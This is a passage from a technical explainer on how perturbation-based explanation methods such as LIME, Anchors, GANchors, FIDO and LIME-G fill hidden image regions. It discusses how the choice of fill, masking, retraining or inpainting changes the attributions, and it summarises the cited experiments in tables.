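| Constant drawn from the surroundings | Similar to the background mean, with more local variation |
| Patch from another image | Similar to the background mean, with stronger contrasts |
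| Shuffled pixels | The shoreline appears most important |

On dry land, the dark fill looks like a new patch of water, which disrupts the prediction and makes the land look important. In water, the same fill only slightly darkens the pixels, so the score is often small. The black corner of the digit has the same problem.

Schlegel and Hänsch tested the explanations on 44 images by removing regions in order of their scores and measuring how well the predicted water still matched the true water (1 is a perfect match). With the ranking from the dark fill, the match stayed close to 0.8 at first and dropped steeply only after 60% to 95% of the regions were gone, depending on the type of scene. The ranking from the background mean did much better in scenes where it marked water as supporting evidence. There, the match fell to about 0.3 after 10% to 30% of the regions were removed. In the other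 scenes, it also placed background first and missed the regions that the network's prediction depended on.

This comparison slightly favours the background mean, because the test replaced water with the average background. Schlegel and Hänsch had first tried random noise, but the network labelled noisy regions as water whatever had been there before. The agreement between three of the fills is also weaker support than it seems, because most of the data is background, so a random patch or a colour from the surroundings is usually background too.

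They also compared squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide with SLIC superpixels of similar size. Larger regions received higher scores because replacing them changes more of the picture, so scores from different region sizes are not comparable. A large square over a narrow river also covered its banks, so both got a single score, while superpixels could follow the river.

### The outline as a clue

Even if a fill erases everything inside a region, the edge between fill and photograph still shows the region's shape. A black patch in the shape of sunglasses, sitting on a face, is good evidence of sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi designed a test to measure how much classifiers use such outlines:

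1. They took pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly, covered the object exactly and measured the accuracy.
2. They cut the same mask into four quarters, moved each to the opposite corner of the picture and measured the accuracy again.

The fill and the covered area are the same in both steps, but the broken mask no longer has a meaningful outline. It also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should be higher in the second step. If the outline helps the network in the first step, the difference in accuracy will be smaller.

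On average, the difference was smaller for black and grey fills than for layer masking, which makes the network skip hidden regions and is explained in the next part. It was especially small for objects with distinctive shapes, such as sunglasses and obelisks. Colour probably contributed, since many sunglasses are black and many obelisks are grey. For other classes, the fill colour led to wrong predictions. With a black fill, the network often labelled prairie grouse as black grouse, and bee-eaters as kites or vultures.

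Superpixels follow the edges in the picture, so the outline of a filled superpixel can reveal the shape of the object behind it, which a filled square would not. The whole-object segments from Segment Anything make it easy to hide an object completely, but with a flat fill they also leave a perfect silhouette. If the classifier recognises the silhouette, its output falls too little and the object's attribution is too low. Superpixel boundaries can also be inaccurate. Lindl and colleagues note that quickshift tends to leave small remnants of an object just outside the superpixel, where no fill covers them.

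### Networks that skip hidden regions

All these problems arise because the classifier needs a value for every pixel. Some networks, such as vision transformers, can run with pixels missing. A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token, which includes a code for the square's position. The network then exchanges information between all the tokens. It can also do this with an incomplete set, so Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of hidden squares. No fill is needed, and $v(S)$ is the output for the remaining tokens.

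Their vision transformer kept its original predictions for much longer than ResNet-50, and its wrong answers were usually related to the original class. To see whether LIME's explanations improved as well, they removed the highest-ranked regions and counted how often the prediction changed. They did this with four rankings for each network:

- the network's own LIME explanation
- the explanation of a second copy, with the same architecture but different random starting values in training
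- the explanation of the other type of network
- a random ranking.

For ResNet-50 with blacked-out squares, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so LIME's ranking was no better than a random one by this test. For the transformer, its own explanation worked best and the second copy's came next, while the other two had little effect. Part of the advantage may come from the transformer itself rather than from dropping tokens. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite work in which transformers still reached up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the picture blacked out.

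Dropping tokens can only remove whole squares, so a superpixel boundary that runs through a square has to move. The position codes of the remaining tokens also show where the gaps are, so in principle the network could still use the outline of the removed region.

A convolutional network cannot drop squares, because its filters slide over a complete grid. Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking instead carries the mask through the network along with the picture. For each layer with filters of $k$ by $k$ cells, it works as follows:

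1. It sets all hidden cells to zero.
2. It fills the hidden cells along the edge with the average of their visible neighbours, then repeats this for the next row of cells until the border is $k$ cells wide.
3. It applies the layer's ordinary filters.
4. It updates the mask, marking an output cell as visible if at least one of the cells that went into it was visible.

If $h$ is the layer's input, $m$ the mask and $g$ the layer's usual operation, then one step is

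$$(h, m) \;\longmapsto\; \big(\, g(\mathrm{Pad}_k(h, m)),\; \mathrm{MaxPool}_k(m) \,\big).$$

Near the end of the network, where it would normally average over all positions, layer masking averages over only the visible ones. The second step is necessary because many filters respond to edges and would react strongly to the boundary of the mask if the visible part ended abruptly in zeros.

With this method, ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet when half of the picture was missing in random squares. Balasubramanian and Feizi also used layer masking in place of a fill in LIME, on 512 images. They covered the 20 regions that LIME ranked highest and measured the remaining accuracy, which should be low if those regions mattered:

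| How LIME hid regions | Quickshift | 16 × 16 squares | SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 57.0% | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| Grey | 34.8% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| Layer masking | 22.9% | 33.4% | 40.6% |

The test filled the regions with grey, which should have favoured the explanations made with grey, so layer masking's lead is convincing. Layer masking's explanations also overlapped more with the objects in the pictures, although this only matters if the network relied on those objects.

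Layer masking still uses some fill. The border in step 2 is a simple fill made from neighbouring values. Step 4 shrinks the hidden area at every layer, so a small hole can close before the end of the network, leaving values that come from its surroundings.

The mask has to apply from the first layer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran networks on a picture with a visual clue and on a matching picture without it. They then replaced the values at the clue's location with those from the second picture, one layer at a time. In early layers, this removed most of the clue's effect on the prediction. In later layers it often did not, because the information had already spread to other locations.

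### Training on masked pictures

Another solution is to train the classifier on masked pictures too, so that they are no longer out-of-distribution. Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half of the squares in each picture blacked out at random. Its predictions then changed much less when they removed squares, and its own LIME explanation clearly beat the other three rankings. This training made little difference for the transformer with dropped tokens.

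Training on images with missing regions works best for the kind of fill it includes, and it does not stop the network from using the outlines of those regions. Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated their broken-mask test on a ResNet-50 whose training had included grey patches. It handled grey well overall, but for sunglasses and megaliths the results still suggested that it used the shape of the mask. Training with many grey silhouettes could even make a network better at recognising objects from them.

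In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained a second network to produce masks marking regions that were enough for the classifier to recognise the object and whose removal made its prediction uncertain. They compared a fixed classifier with one that kept training on the masked pictures. The highlighted region missed the object in 35.7% of pictures with the fixed classifier and 33.4% with continued training.

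A second measure, however, got worse. It runs a classifier on an enlarged crop of the highlighted region and gives a low score if a small crop is enough for a confident correct answer. The score rose from 0.07 with the fixed classifier to 0.13 with continued training. The highlighted regions matched the object more closely but were no better for classifying it. Phang and colleagues warn that continued training finds regions that could matter to any classifier of this kind, and may be unsuitable for explaining a specific one.

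A surrogate model stays closer to the original. The original classifier $f$ remains unchanged, and a second network $g$ learns to predict its output for the complete picture from the visible regions alone. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(X_S, S) - f(X)\big)^2\Big]$$

over real images $X$ and random sets $S$ of visible superpixels, where $X_S$ is the visible part. The best possible $g$ returns the average of $f$ over all real images that share those visible regions. Its output can then serve as $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula, with no need to run $f$ on a damaged picture. The difference from ordinary retraining is the target: $g$ learns to reproduce the original's answers, including its mistakes, and not the correct labels.

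### Correcting only the outputs

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a much smaller change. In one of their examples, a vision transformer correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when black squares cover other parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible. They measure such shifts by comparing how often each class occurs among the predictions. If $p_c$ is the share of intact pictures that receive class $c$ and $q_c$ the share of altered ones, the bias is

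$$\sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c} .$$

With two equally common classes, a shift to 90% "healthy" answers gives about 0.37. The measure compares only totals, so it would also be zero if the altered pictures had the right proportions but every answer was wrong.

Their method, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds one linear step before the raw class scores are converted into probabilities. MCal replaces the vector of scores $s$ with $Ws + b$, and chooses the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that masked pictures get the class that the original classifier gave the complete picture. This is a surrogate model reduced to a single layer. The training problem is convex, so any minimum the training finds is the best possible. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of hidden regions, because the bias grows as more of the picture is hidden.

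MCal often reduced the bias as well as retraining did, or better, on brain scans, chest X-rays, tissue images, text and tables. It also improved the scores of LIME and SHAP explanations on the brain scans. Sridhar and colleagues contrast it with a 2025 method by Decker, Tresp and Buettner, which corrects a classifier's confidence on altered pictures but not its drift towards particular classes.

MCal warrants caution for two reasons. First, it works only from the classifier's scores, so two altered pictures with the same scores get the same corrected answer, even if the tumour is visible in only one. Second, a training scan with a tumour keeps the target "tumour" even when black squares cover the tumour, which teaches the correction to keep the original answer where possible. Sridhar and colleagues consider it an improvement when corrected outputs change less in response to hidden regions,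 but an explanation depends on the output changing when the evidence is hidden.

### Whether it is still the same classifier

Balasubramanian and Feizi object to retraining because it produces a different model, and explaining that model may reveal little about the original. Jain and colleagues' experiment with four rankings supports this. The second copy of the transformer had the same architecture and training data as the first and differed only in its random initialization, yet its explanation worked less well on the first copy than the first copy's own explanation did. Retraining on masked pictures also changes the training data, so the difference could easily be larger.

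Retraining could also change the classifier in a way that makes its explanations misleading. When half of every picture is missing, no single clue is always available, so training favours a classifier that uses several. If the wolf classifier that relied on snow were retrained this way, many training pictures would hide the snow and show parts of the wolf, so it would have to learn something about the animal. Explanations of the retrained classifier would then highlight fur as well as snow, making the original look better than it is.

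A surrogate that copies the original's outputs can make the opposite error and give credit to regions the original does not use. Suppose a classifier uses only the animal, but every wolf in the data stands in snow. When the mask hides the wolf and leaves the snow visible, the surrogate correctly predicts that the original would output "wolf" for the complete picture, so the snow gets credit. This can happen even when the two models agree closely on real pictures.

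The objection is weaker against dropping tokens and layer masking. Neither changes the network's weights, and with nothing hidden both give exactly the original output. They run the network in a way it did not encounter in training, so it could still behave unusually, but they add no foreign pixels that could affect its output. Both need access to the inside of the network, so they can't be used on a classifier that a company offers only over the internet. MCal needs only the scores, but it alters the classifier. According to Sridhar and colleagues, it improved accuracy even with nothing hidden, so it must have changed the predictions for some complete pictures.

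Developers can avoid the objection for a classifier they are still building by training it on masked images from the start and deploying that same version. The explanation and the predictions then come from the same model, but the masks and fills used in training may still differ from those used in the explanation.

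## Superimposing other images on the hidden regions

Another way to avoid flat patches, without changing the classifier, is to fill the hidden superpixels with parts of other photographs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) did this in *Anchors*, two years after they introduced LIME with a grey fill. LIME's explanation gives every superpixel a number, while the explanation in *Anchors* is a small set of superpixels, called an anchor, that is enough to keep the classifier's answer almost regardless of what the rest of the picture shows.

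The idea came with an example from text, in which a program that sorts film reviews labels "This movie is not bad" as positive. The words "not" and "bad" together form an anchor, because the label almost always stays positive when other words replace the rest. The word "not" alone is not an anchor, since "not good" is negative. LIME would give "not" a single positive coefficient for this review, which a reader might wrongly apply to other reviews.

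For an image, the method tests a candidate set of superpixels as follows:

1. It keeps the superpixels in the set unchanged.
2. It lays another image over the remaining superpixels.
3. It runs the classifier on this composite and checks whether the top class is still the original one.
4. It repeats this with other images and calculates how often the class survived.

### Precision and coverage

Let $c(x)$ be the class that the classifier ranks first for the original image and $\tilde{x}$ a random composite. The precision of a set $A$ is the probability that the class survives when all of $A$ is visible:

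$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \Pr\big[\,c(\tilde{x}) = c(x) \;\big|\; \text{every superpixel in } A \text{ is visible}\,\big].$$

The set is an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Precision depends only on the top class in each composite, so the probability of "beagle" could drop from 0.9 to 0.3 in every composite without lowering the precision, provided no other class overtakes it. A composite in which "beagle" comes a close second counts as a complete failure.

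The set of all superpixels always has a precision of 1, but it explains nothing. The method therefore prefers the anchor with the highest coverage, which is the probability that a random sample contains everything in the anchor:

$$\mathrm{cov}(A) = \Pr\big[\text{every superpixel in } A \text{ is visible}\big].$$

Coverage has a useful meaning for tables of data. Seldon's *Anchors*, the guide to a software library called Alibi, gives an example in which a classifier predicts that someone has a low income. The anchor is that the person has never married and is recorded as a child in the household. Its coverage is 0.13, so the rule applies to about 13% of people, and a user can apply the rule to someone new.

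For images, coverage describes only how superpixels are masked. If a coin flip decides whether each superpixel stays visible, an anchor of $k$ superpixels has a coverage of $2^{-k}$, regardless of what it shows. Three superpixels of sky and three of a dog's face both have a coverage of 0.125. Preferring high coverage therefore means preferring fewer superpixels, and coverage does not measure how many other photographs the explanation applies to.

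### Searching for an anchor

A picture with 15 superpixels has 32,768 possible sets, and each needs many composites to estimate its precision. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved that finding the smallest sufficient set for a neural network is NP-complete even with a fixed fill, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. The anchors method uses a shortcut that builds the set one superpixel at a time:

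1. It starts with the empty set.
2. It forms a new candidate for each remaining superpixel by adding it to the current set.
3. It estimates the precision of the candidates and keeps the best.
4. It stops if it is confident that the precision exceeds 0.95. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

For an anchor of four superpixels, this means comparing 15 + 14 + 13 + 12 = 54 candidates. Step 3 saves further work by testing some candidates more than others. It keeps a confidence range for each candidate's precision and draws new composites only for the current best candidate and the alternative whose range has the highest upper limit. It stops when that alternative can no longer be better by more than a small tolerance.

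One bad early choice would spoil the rest of this search, so Ribeiro and colleagues kept the ten best candidates in each round instead of one. With their tolerance of 0.1, a candidate could be up to 10 percentage points worse than the best and still be kept. An anchor is therefore a sufficient set, but not always the smallest one.

The repeated sampling makes the method slow. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 61 seconds per ImageNet photograph. They cut this to 32 seconds by storing partly built anchors and reusing them for similar photographs. If a stored anchor contains a cat's ears, for example, their program starts the next search from the most similar superpixels in the new photograph.

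### The same superpixels under two fills

Suppose the candidate for a photograph of a beagle consists of the head and one ear. When each hidden superpixel is filled with its mean colour, the classifier outputs "beagle" for 96 of 100 composites, an estimated precision of 0.96. When other photographs are laid over the hidden superpixels, the count falls to 80, a precision of 0.80. The head and ear therefore pass the threshold only with the first fill. With the second, the search would continue and perhaps add the chest and a leg. A user would then conclude that the classifier relies on more of the dog, even though only the fill has changed.

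A result of 96 out of 100 would not be enough to decide the first case. If the true precision is 0.96, it takes roughly 1,000 composites to be 95% sure that it exceeds 0.95. A result of 80 out of 100 is low enough to reject the candidate without testing more composites.

These numbers are invented, but Bassan and colleagues measured a much larger effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used three methods to find sets of pixels that should be enough for a classifier's answer. They then changed the other pixels in three ways and counted how often the sets were still sufficient:

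| Change to the other pixels | Anchors | Sufficient input subsets | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes chosen to mislead the classifier | 97.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| Random values | 91.1% | 90.7% | 94.1% |
| All black | 16.1% | 46.1% | 16.7% |
| *Average share of pixels in the set* | 9% | 2% | 40% |

The small changes in the first row leave most of the digit readable, so it is a different kind of test from the other two rows, where the pixels are replaced outright. Most of the anchors that passed with random values failed with black, even though black is the natural background of these digits. A black fill erases every stroke outside the anchor, and the remaining fragment may look like another digit or like none.

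The size of the sufficient sets also depends on the fill. Bassan and colleagues trained networks to output a sufficient set along with each answer. The sets contained 0.65% of the pixels on average when training filled the other pixels with random values, and 23.7% when it filled them with black. A claim that certain pixels are enough for the classifier is therefore incomplete unless the fill is specified.

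### The beagle

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated the image version on a photograph that Inception-v3, a convolutional network, had classified as a beagle. The anchor consisted of several parts of the dog, which suggests that the network used the animal and not its surroundings. In some of the composites that the network labelled "beagle" with a probability above 90%, parts of the dog appeared under water, in the sky or attached to a human body.

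Ribeiro and colleagues called these pictures "admittedly bizarre", but learned from them that the network could confidently identify a beagle without the legs and dog's body a person would expect. Ordinary photographs would hardly reveal this, because nearly every beagle in them has a beagle's body. A fill that produced only plausible pictures would not reveal it either.

A composite is easier to interpret when it keeps its original class than when it loses it. If the network still predicts "beagle" after a human body is superimposed on the hidden regions, it evidently did not need the parts that were replaced, unless the overlay contained another dog. If it predicts "swimming trunks" instead, the visible parts may have been too weak as evidence for "beagle", or they may have been sufficient alone but weaker than the evidence for trunks. Both cases count as failures of the anchor when its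 precision is calculated.

### What a perturbation distribution has to do

In their discussion of limitations, Ribeiro and colleagues write that any method of this kind needs a perturbation distribution that is "expressive enough to reveal the model's behavior" and that acts on components people can interpret.

A distribution can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Changing each pixel independently could reveal a lot about a classifier, but the resulting list of scores would be unreadable. Filling superpixels with their mean colour is easy to interpret, but it cannot reveal whether a classifier relies on average colour. Superimposing photographs meets both requirements fairly well, because it changes whole superpixels and introduces a huge variety of colours, textures and objects.

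Ribeiro and colleagues still considered finding good distributions an open problem for some kinds of data. They described the image version as quite unrealistic and said that its explanations gave some insight but "cannot be used for comparison of explanations across images". They gave no reason, but there are at least two. A superpixel exists only in its own photograph, so it can't be applied to another image the way a rule like "never married" can be applied to another person. The precision also depends on how strongly the overlays pull the network's prediction away from its original label for a particular photograph. A cat with faint markings might need six superpixels to keep its label where a zebra needs one, even if the network uses the same share of each animal.

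For text and tables, their samples were closer to real data. They replaced words with similar words of the same part of speech and took table values from real records. However, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) analysed the official code for text in *A Sea of Words* and found that its default differs from the published description. The default replaces each word outside the anchor with probability 1/2.

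The main evidence that anchors help people comes from a study that did not test anchors made of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a classifier's answers on new cases after seeing explanations of earlier ones. In two tasks, the classifier answered questions about a picture. Students who saw one anchor were right 93% and 99% of the time when they made a prediction, compared with 58% and 76% for those who saw one LIME explanation. The anchors in these tasks consisted of words in the question, and the picture stayed the same throughout.

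### Real pixels in an unreal picture

Each superpixel in a composite is copied intact from a real photograph. The composite is unrealistic because it combines superpixels from two different photographs, which can put a dog's ears on a coral reef. David, Keane and Noh (2019) made this objection to the original method in *GANchors*. They argued that both images come from the data distribution but their mixture is an outlier, and that an explanation based on outliers is not trustworthy.

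Part of the problem is that an overlay follows the outline of the superpixels, so a composite has many sudden changes in colour and lighting along irregular lines. Blending the edges would solve only this part.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, show that the combination matters even for whole objects. They cut 12,321 objects out of ImageNet photographs. They removed the main object from 1,137 other photographs with an inpainting model, checked each result by eye, and pasted the cut-out objects into these scenes. To measure how well an object suited a scene, they compared its class with the class of the object originally there. They counted two classes as close if ten existing classifiers represented them similarly.

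They tested 35 networks on these pictures. Accuracy fell steadily as the object and the scene became less related, by between 9 and 19 percentage points from the closest pairings to the most distant. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position, and also in a further 30,000 composites when they accounted for how abrupt the edges were. Visual mismatches between object and scene, such as different lighting, may still have contributed.

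A scene is also evidence of which object is in it. Given the empty scenes, six representative networks named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. So superimposing a reef on a dog's surroundings removes some evidence for "dog" and adds some for "fish".

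An anchor's precision must therefore depend on the collection of images the overlays come from. If a set of superpixels has a precision of 0.97 with photographs of related scenes, a 9-point drop with unrelated ones would put it well below the threshold. The effect on anchors could be even larger than in these experiments, because an anchor shows only parts of an object, while the overlays usually contain complete objects.

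Bersch and colleagues also examined the internal workings of several vision transformers and found composites that were misclassified even though many image patches indicated the right object. In the network they studied most closely, the right class was still among the top five in 98.7% of these cases, typically in second place. The anchors method would count all of these cases as failures, although the network had detected evidence for the right class.

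### The two fills in Alibi

If the user supplies a collection of photographs, the Alibi library superimposes them on the hidden superpixels. Otherwise, it fills each hidden superpixel with its mean colour. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for ImageNet*, a worked example with a tabby cat and 15 superpixels, uses the mean colour and mentions superimposed images only as an alternative, so a user who follows it gets an anchor based on a fixed fill.

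The masks also differ from the published description, in which Ribeiro and colleagues lay another image over all the superpixels outside the anchor. According to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_image module*, the library hides each of these superpixels with probability 0.5 by default, so about half of them usually remain visible.

Hiding superpixels outside the anchor by coin flip makes the test much easier to pass because, as with LIME, coin flips rarely hide a whole object. If a dog covers five superpixels and any one of them is enough for the classifier, it still predicts "dog" in about 97% of samples with nothing held fixed, so the empty set counts as an anchor. Seldon says an empty anchor means that no particular features are necessary for the prediction. Here, no single superpixel is necessary, but the classifier depends entirely on the dog. If the method covered everything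 outside the anchor, the empty set would fail the test and any one of the five superpixels would pass.

Users can raise the probability of hiding a superpixel to bring the test closer to the published description. Alibi also stores examples in which the anchor was visible but the class changed. Inspecting these can show whether a particular object in the overlay caused the change.

### Letting a generative network draw the rest

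David and colleagues kept the anchors method but replaced the superimposed images with a fill that should suit the visible superpixels. They decided against inpainting models for two reasons. An anchor usually covers a small part of the picture, so the hole is much larger than most of these models were designed to fill. The best model for irregular holes also produced only one completion for each mask, while estimating precision requires many.

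They used a generative adversarial network (GAN) instead. Its generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. During training, a second network learns to distinguish these images from real ones, and the generator improves until this becomes difficult. The space of all latent vectors is called the latent space. For handwritten digits, the latent vector had 100 numbers.

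An ordinary generator has no input for "keep these superpixels", so David and colleagues searched the latent space for images that happened to match them. Let $m_A$ be 1 for every pixel in the candidate set $A$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $G(t)$ be the image that the generator makes from the latent vector $t$. The search works like this:

1. It draws a random $t$.
2. It measures the mismatch $\lVert m_A \odot (x - G(t)) \rVert$ between the original and the generated image, using only the pixels in $A$. (The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.)
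3. It adjusts $t$ by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the mismatch, until the mismatch is below a threshold $\xi$.
4. It copies the original superpixels over the generated ones, because the match is only approximate:

$$\tilde{x} = m_A \odot x + (1 - m_A) \odot G(t) .$$

Different starting points lead to different images, which provides the variety that the inpainting model lacked. A stricter threshold $\xi$ makes the parts fit together better, but the search takes longer and the images become more alike. David and colleagues noticed that the search always stopped just below $\xi$ and missed closer matches, so they varied the threshold from sample to sample, using strict values less often because fewer images can satisfy them.

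The search was slow at first, but two changes made it faster. Some of the generator's layers rescaled their inputs using averages from its training, and these averages did not suit the adjusted latent vectors. Using the current batch's averages instead cut the search time by a factor of almost eight. David and colleagues then trained an encoder, a network that takes the visible part of a digit and proposes eight latent vectors as starting points. They trained it to propose starting points that reproduced the visible part but differed from one another.

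They compared the fills on MNIST with a classifier that was 99% accurate. Each digit had 15 superpixels:

| Fill | Precision | Superpixels in the anchor | Minutes per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superimposed images | 0.982 | 4.2 | 0.08 |
| Generated, basic search | not reported | not reported | 34.87 |
| Generated, batch averages | 0.987 | 1.87 | 4.46 |
| Generated, with encoder | 0.993 | 1.63 | 1.62 |

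Anchors computed with the encoder were less than half as large as those computed with superimposed images and slightly more precise, but each took about 20 times as long. The comparison used one test image of each digit, with three runs per image, so the small differences between the two generated fills could easily be due to chance.

The gain in precision means little, because the search only accepts sets with precision above 0.95, so every method scores highly. The three precision values also come from different tests, since each measures how often the prediction stays the same under that method's own fill. The precision of 0.993 on generated digits is therefore not comparable with the 0.982 on superimposed images.

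### Why a few strokes are enough

David and colleagues pointed out a problem with the smaller, seemingly better anchors. Once a few strokes of a "2" are visible, few other digits can contain them, so the generator, which has learned to draw real digits, mostly completes the picture as another "2". The classifier then correctly labels it a "2", and the strokes count as sufficient. They acknowledged that this weakens the explanation, because the strokes may matter to the classifier or may only accompany other strokes that do.

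A classifier might recognise a "2" only by the flat line at the bottom, while the candidate set contains only the curve at the top. Whenever the generator completes the curve into a "2", it also draws the line, so the classifier recognises the digit. The curve therefore reaches a precision close to 1 although the classifier ignores it. With superimposed images, the line would usually be missing, and the curve would fail the precision test.

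Let $q$ be the probability that a digit is a "2", given the visible strokes. If the generator draws realistic digits in the right proportions and the classifier labels 99% of them correctly, the precision is within about one percentage point of $q$. Since $q$ depends on handwriting and not on the classifier, any other classifier with the same accuracy would get nearly the same precision for the same strokes, whichever parts of the digit it used. We therefore learn less from the anchor about a particular classifier as the fill becomes more realistic and the classifier more accurate.

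The encoder may add to the problem, since some of its starting points already look like the original digit. Inpainting models can have the same effect. Lindl and colleagues found that one such model rebuilt hidden objects from traces at the edge of the mask.

David and colleagues nevertheless preferred generated fills, because results with superimposed images can depend on chance features of those images. Both objections are sound, and testing the same set with both fills helps to separate them. A set that passes both tests is probably sufficient for the classifier. If a set passes only with generated fills, either the generator restored the real evidence or the superimposed images changed the classifier's output.

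The second experiment of David and colleagues needs the same check. They divided each face into ten superpixels to explain a network that detects whether a person in a photograph is smiling. The anchors they show consist of the mouth, the lower face or both, and have a precision of 1.0. A network that used only the eyes could produce the same anchors, because a generator that has to match a smiling mouth will also tend to draw raised cheeks and narrowed eyes.

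The method also depends on having a suitable generator. For the face images, the encoder produced blurred and nearly identical results, so David and colleagues went back to random starting points. For ImageNet, the best generators of the time needed a class label as input. When the classes were chosen at random, the search rarely found an image that matched the visible superpixels, so they gave up on ImageNet. The network in Ribeiro and colleagues' beagle example had been trained on that dataset.

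## Filling hidden regions with an inpainting model

An inpainting model takes the visible pixels as input, so unlike the generator in *GANchors*, it doesn't need a search for an image that matches them. David and colleagues' two objections, that the holes are large and that each mask gets only one completion, still apply to most methods that use inpainting.

### An average over plausible completions

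When part of a photograph is missing, many different pictures are consistent with the rest. An ideal conditional fill would take all of them into account, each in proportion to its probability. Let $X$ be a random image from the data distribution, $X_S$ its pixels in the visible superpixels and $X_{\bar S}$ its other pixels. The output with only $S$ visible is then

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \;\big|\; X_S = x_S \,\big].$$

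Inpainting keeps the original classifier and averages its predictions over plausible fills for the hidden region, while a surrogate model learns to predict that average. Zintgraf and colleagues used the average in 2017 in prediction difference analysis, which hides one patch at a time. Sarpong and Commey note that this avoids off-manifold images but requires a model of the conditional distribution. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to hiding several separate regions at once.

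Suppose a mask hides the middle of a sofa. In 60% of real photographs with the same visible parts, a dog lies there and the classifier's output for "dog" is 0.95. In the other 40%, the sofa is empty and the output is 0.05. The average output is 0.59. If an inpainting model returns a single completion, the classifier outputs either 0.95 or 0.05. A model that averages the possible pictures instead of the outputs would draw a half-transparent dog, which is unlike any real image.

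One completion per mask is enough if the model draws it at random. The outputs in this example have a standard deviation of 0.44, but LIME's regression averages over its samples, so even if every sample varied this much, the randomness would add an error of only about 0.03 to a coefficient with 1,000 samples. A model that always draws the most likely completion makes the same error every time, and more samples do not reduce it. DeepFill and LaMa, the two models that researchers have most often combined with LIME, produce only one possible completion for a given picture and mask, so they don't provide the average that the formula requires.

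### FIDO

Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, does not score fixed superpixels. It searches for a small region that is enough for the classifier, using a 56 by 56 grid of numbers that it enlarges to the size of the picture. Each number $\theta_u$ is the probability that pixel $u$ stays visible, and all of them start at 0.5. The search then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a batch of masks from these probabilities.
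2. It fills the hidden pixels with an inpainting model.
3. It runs the classifier and computes the log-odds of the class, $s = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. It adjusts the probabilities to reduce the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ -s(\tilde{x}) + \lambda \sum_u z_u \Big].$$

The first term rewards pictures that the classifier still recognises, and the second penalises visible pixels. The probabilities therefore stay high only where the classifier relies on the original content. These probabilities form the explanation, which takes about a minute to compute on one graphics processor.

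FIDO can also search for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction, by minimising $s$ plus a penalty on hidden pixels. Chang and colleagues found more stray marks in these explanations. They suspect this version is too easy, because a fill only has to raise the probability of any one of the 999 other classes. Keeping a particular class is harder, so they used the first version for their main tests.

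They compared six fills on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. One measure was the saliency metric, the enlarged-crop score that Phang and colleagues also used. If the smallest rectangle around the highlighted region covers a share $a$ of the picture and its enlarged content gets the class probability $p$, the score is

$$\log \max(a,\, 0.05) - \log p ,$$

and lower is better. The other measure, localization error, is the share of pictures in which the rectangle does not match the box that a person drew around the object. A match requires the area common to both boxes to be more than half of the area they cover together.

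| Fill | Saliency metric | Localization error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of the training images | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| DeepFill | −0.021 | 57.0% |

DeepFill did best on the first measure and worst on the second. These results are compatible because FIDO with DeepFill highlights small areas, such as part of a goose, which cannot match a box around the whole animal. In one photograph, it also highlighted the net around a fish. That counts as a localization error, but the classifier may well use the net.

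### LIME-G

Agarwal and Nguyen made a smaller change. They kept LIME as it was, with 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples, and replaced only the grey fill with the output of DeepFill. They called the result LIME-G. They did the same with a method that slides a square patch across the picture and with MP2, a search for the smallest area whose removal destroys the prediction. The tests used 2,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly:

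| Method | Localization error, simple fill | Localization error, DeepFill | Deletion score, simple fill | Deletion score, DeepFill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |
| FIDO | – | 27.9% | – | 0.164 |

The deletion score is the average probability of the class as a program removes pixels in order of attribution, so lower is better. LIME-G had the lowest score of all, and it also improved on LIME on Places365, a dataset of scenes (0.158 against 0.192). The test replaced pixels with zeros, which is closer to LIME's grey fill than to inpainting, so it should not have favoured LIME-G.

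The gain in localization is small, only 30 of the 2,000 photographs. LIME and LIME-G were about equal on the saliency metric. Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that both methods usually highlight the same superpixels, so the rectangles around them are similar too.

With DeepFill, the classifier's top classes for the altered pictures were spread almost evenly and no longer clustered on jigsaw puzzles and mazes. For a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, the outputs with the grey fill were close to zero whatever was hidden, while those with DeepFill were often high and fell when the dog's eye was hidden. This variation gives a regression information about which regions matter.

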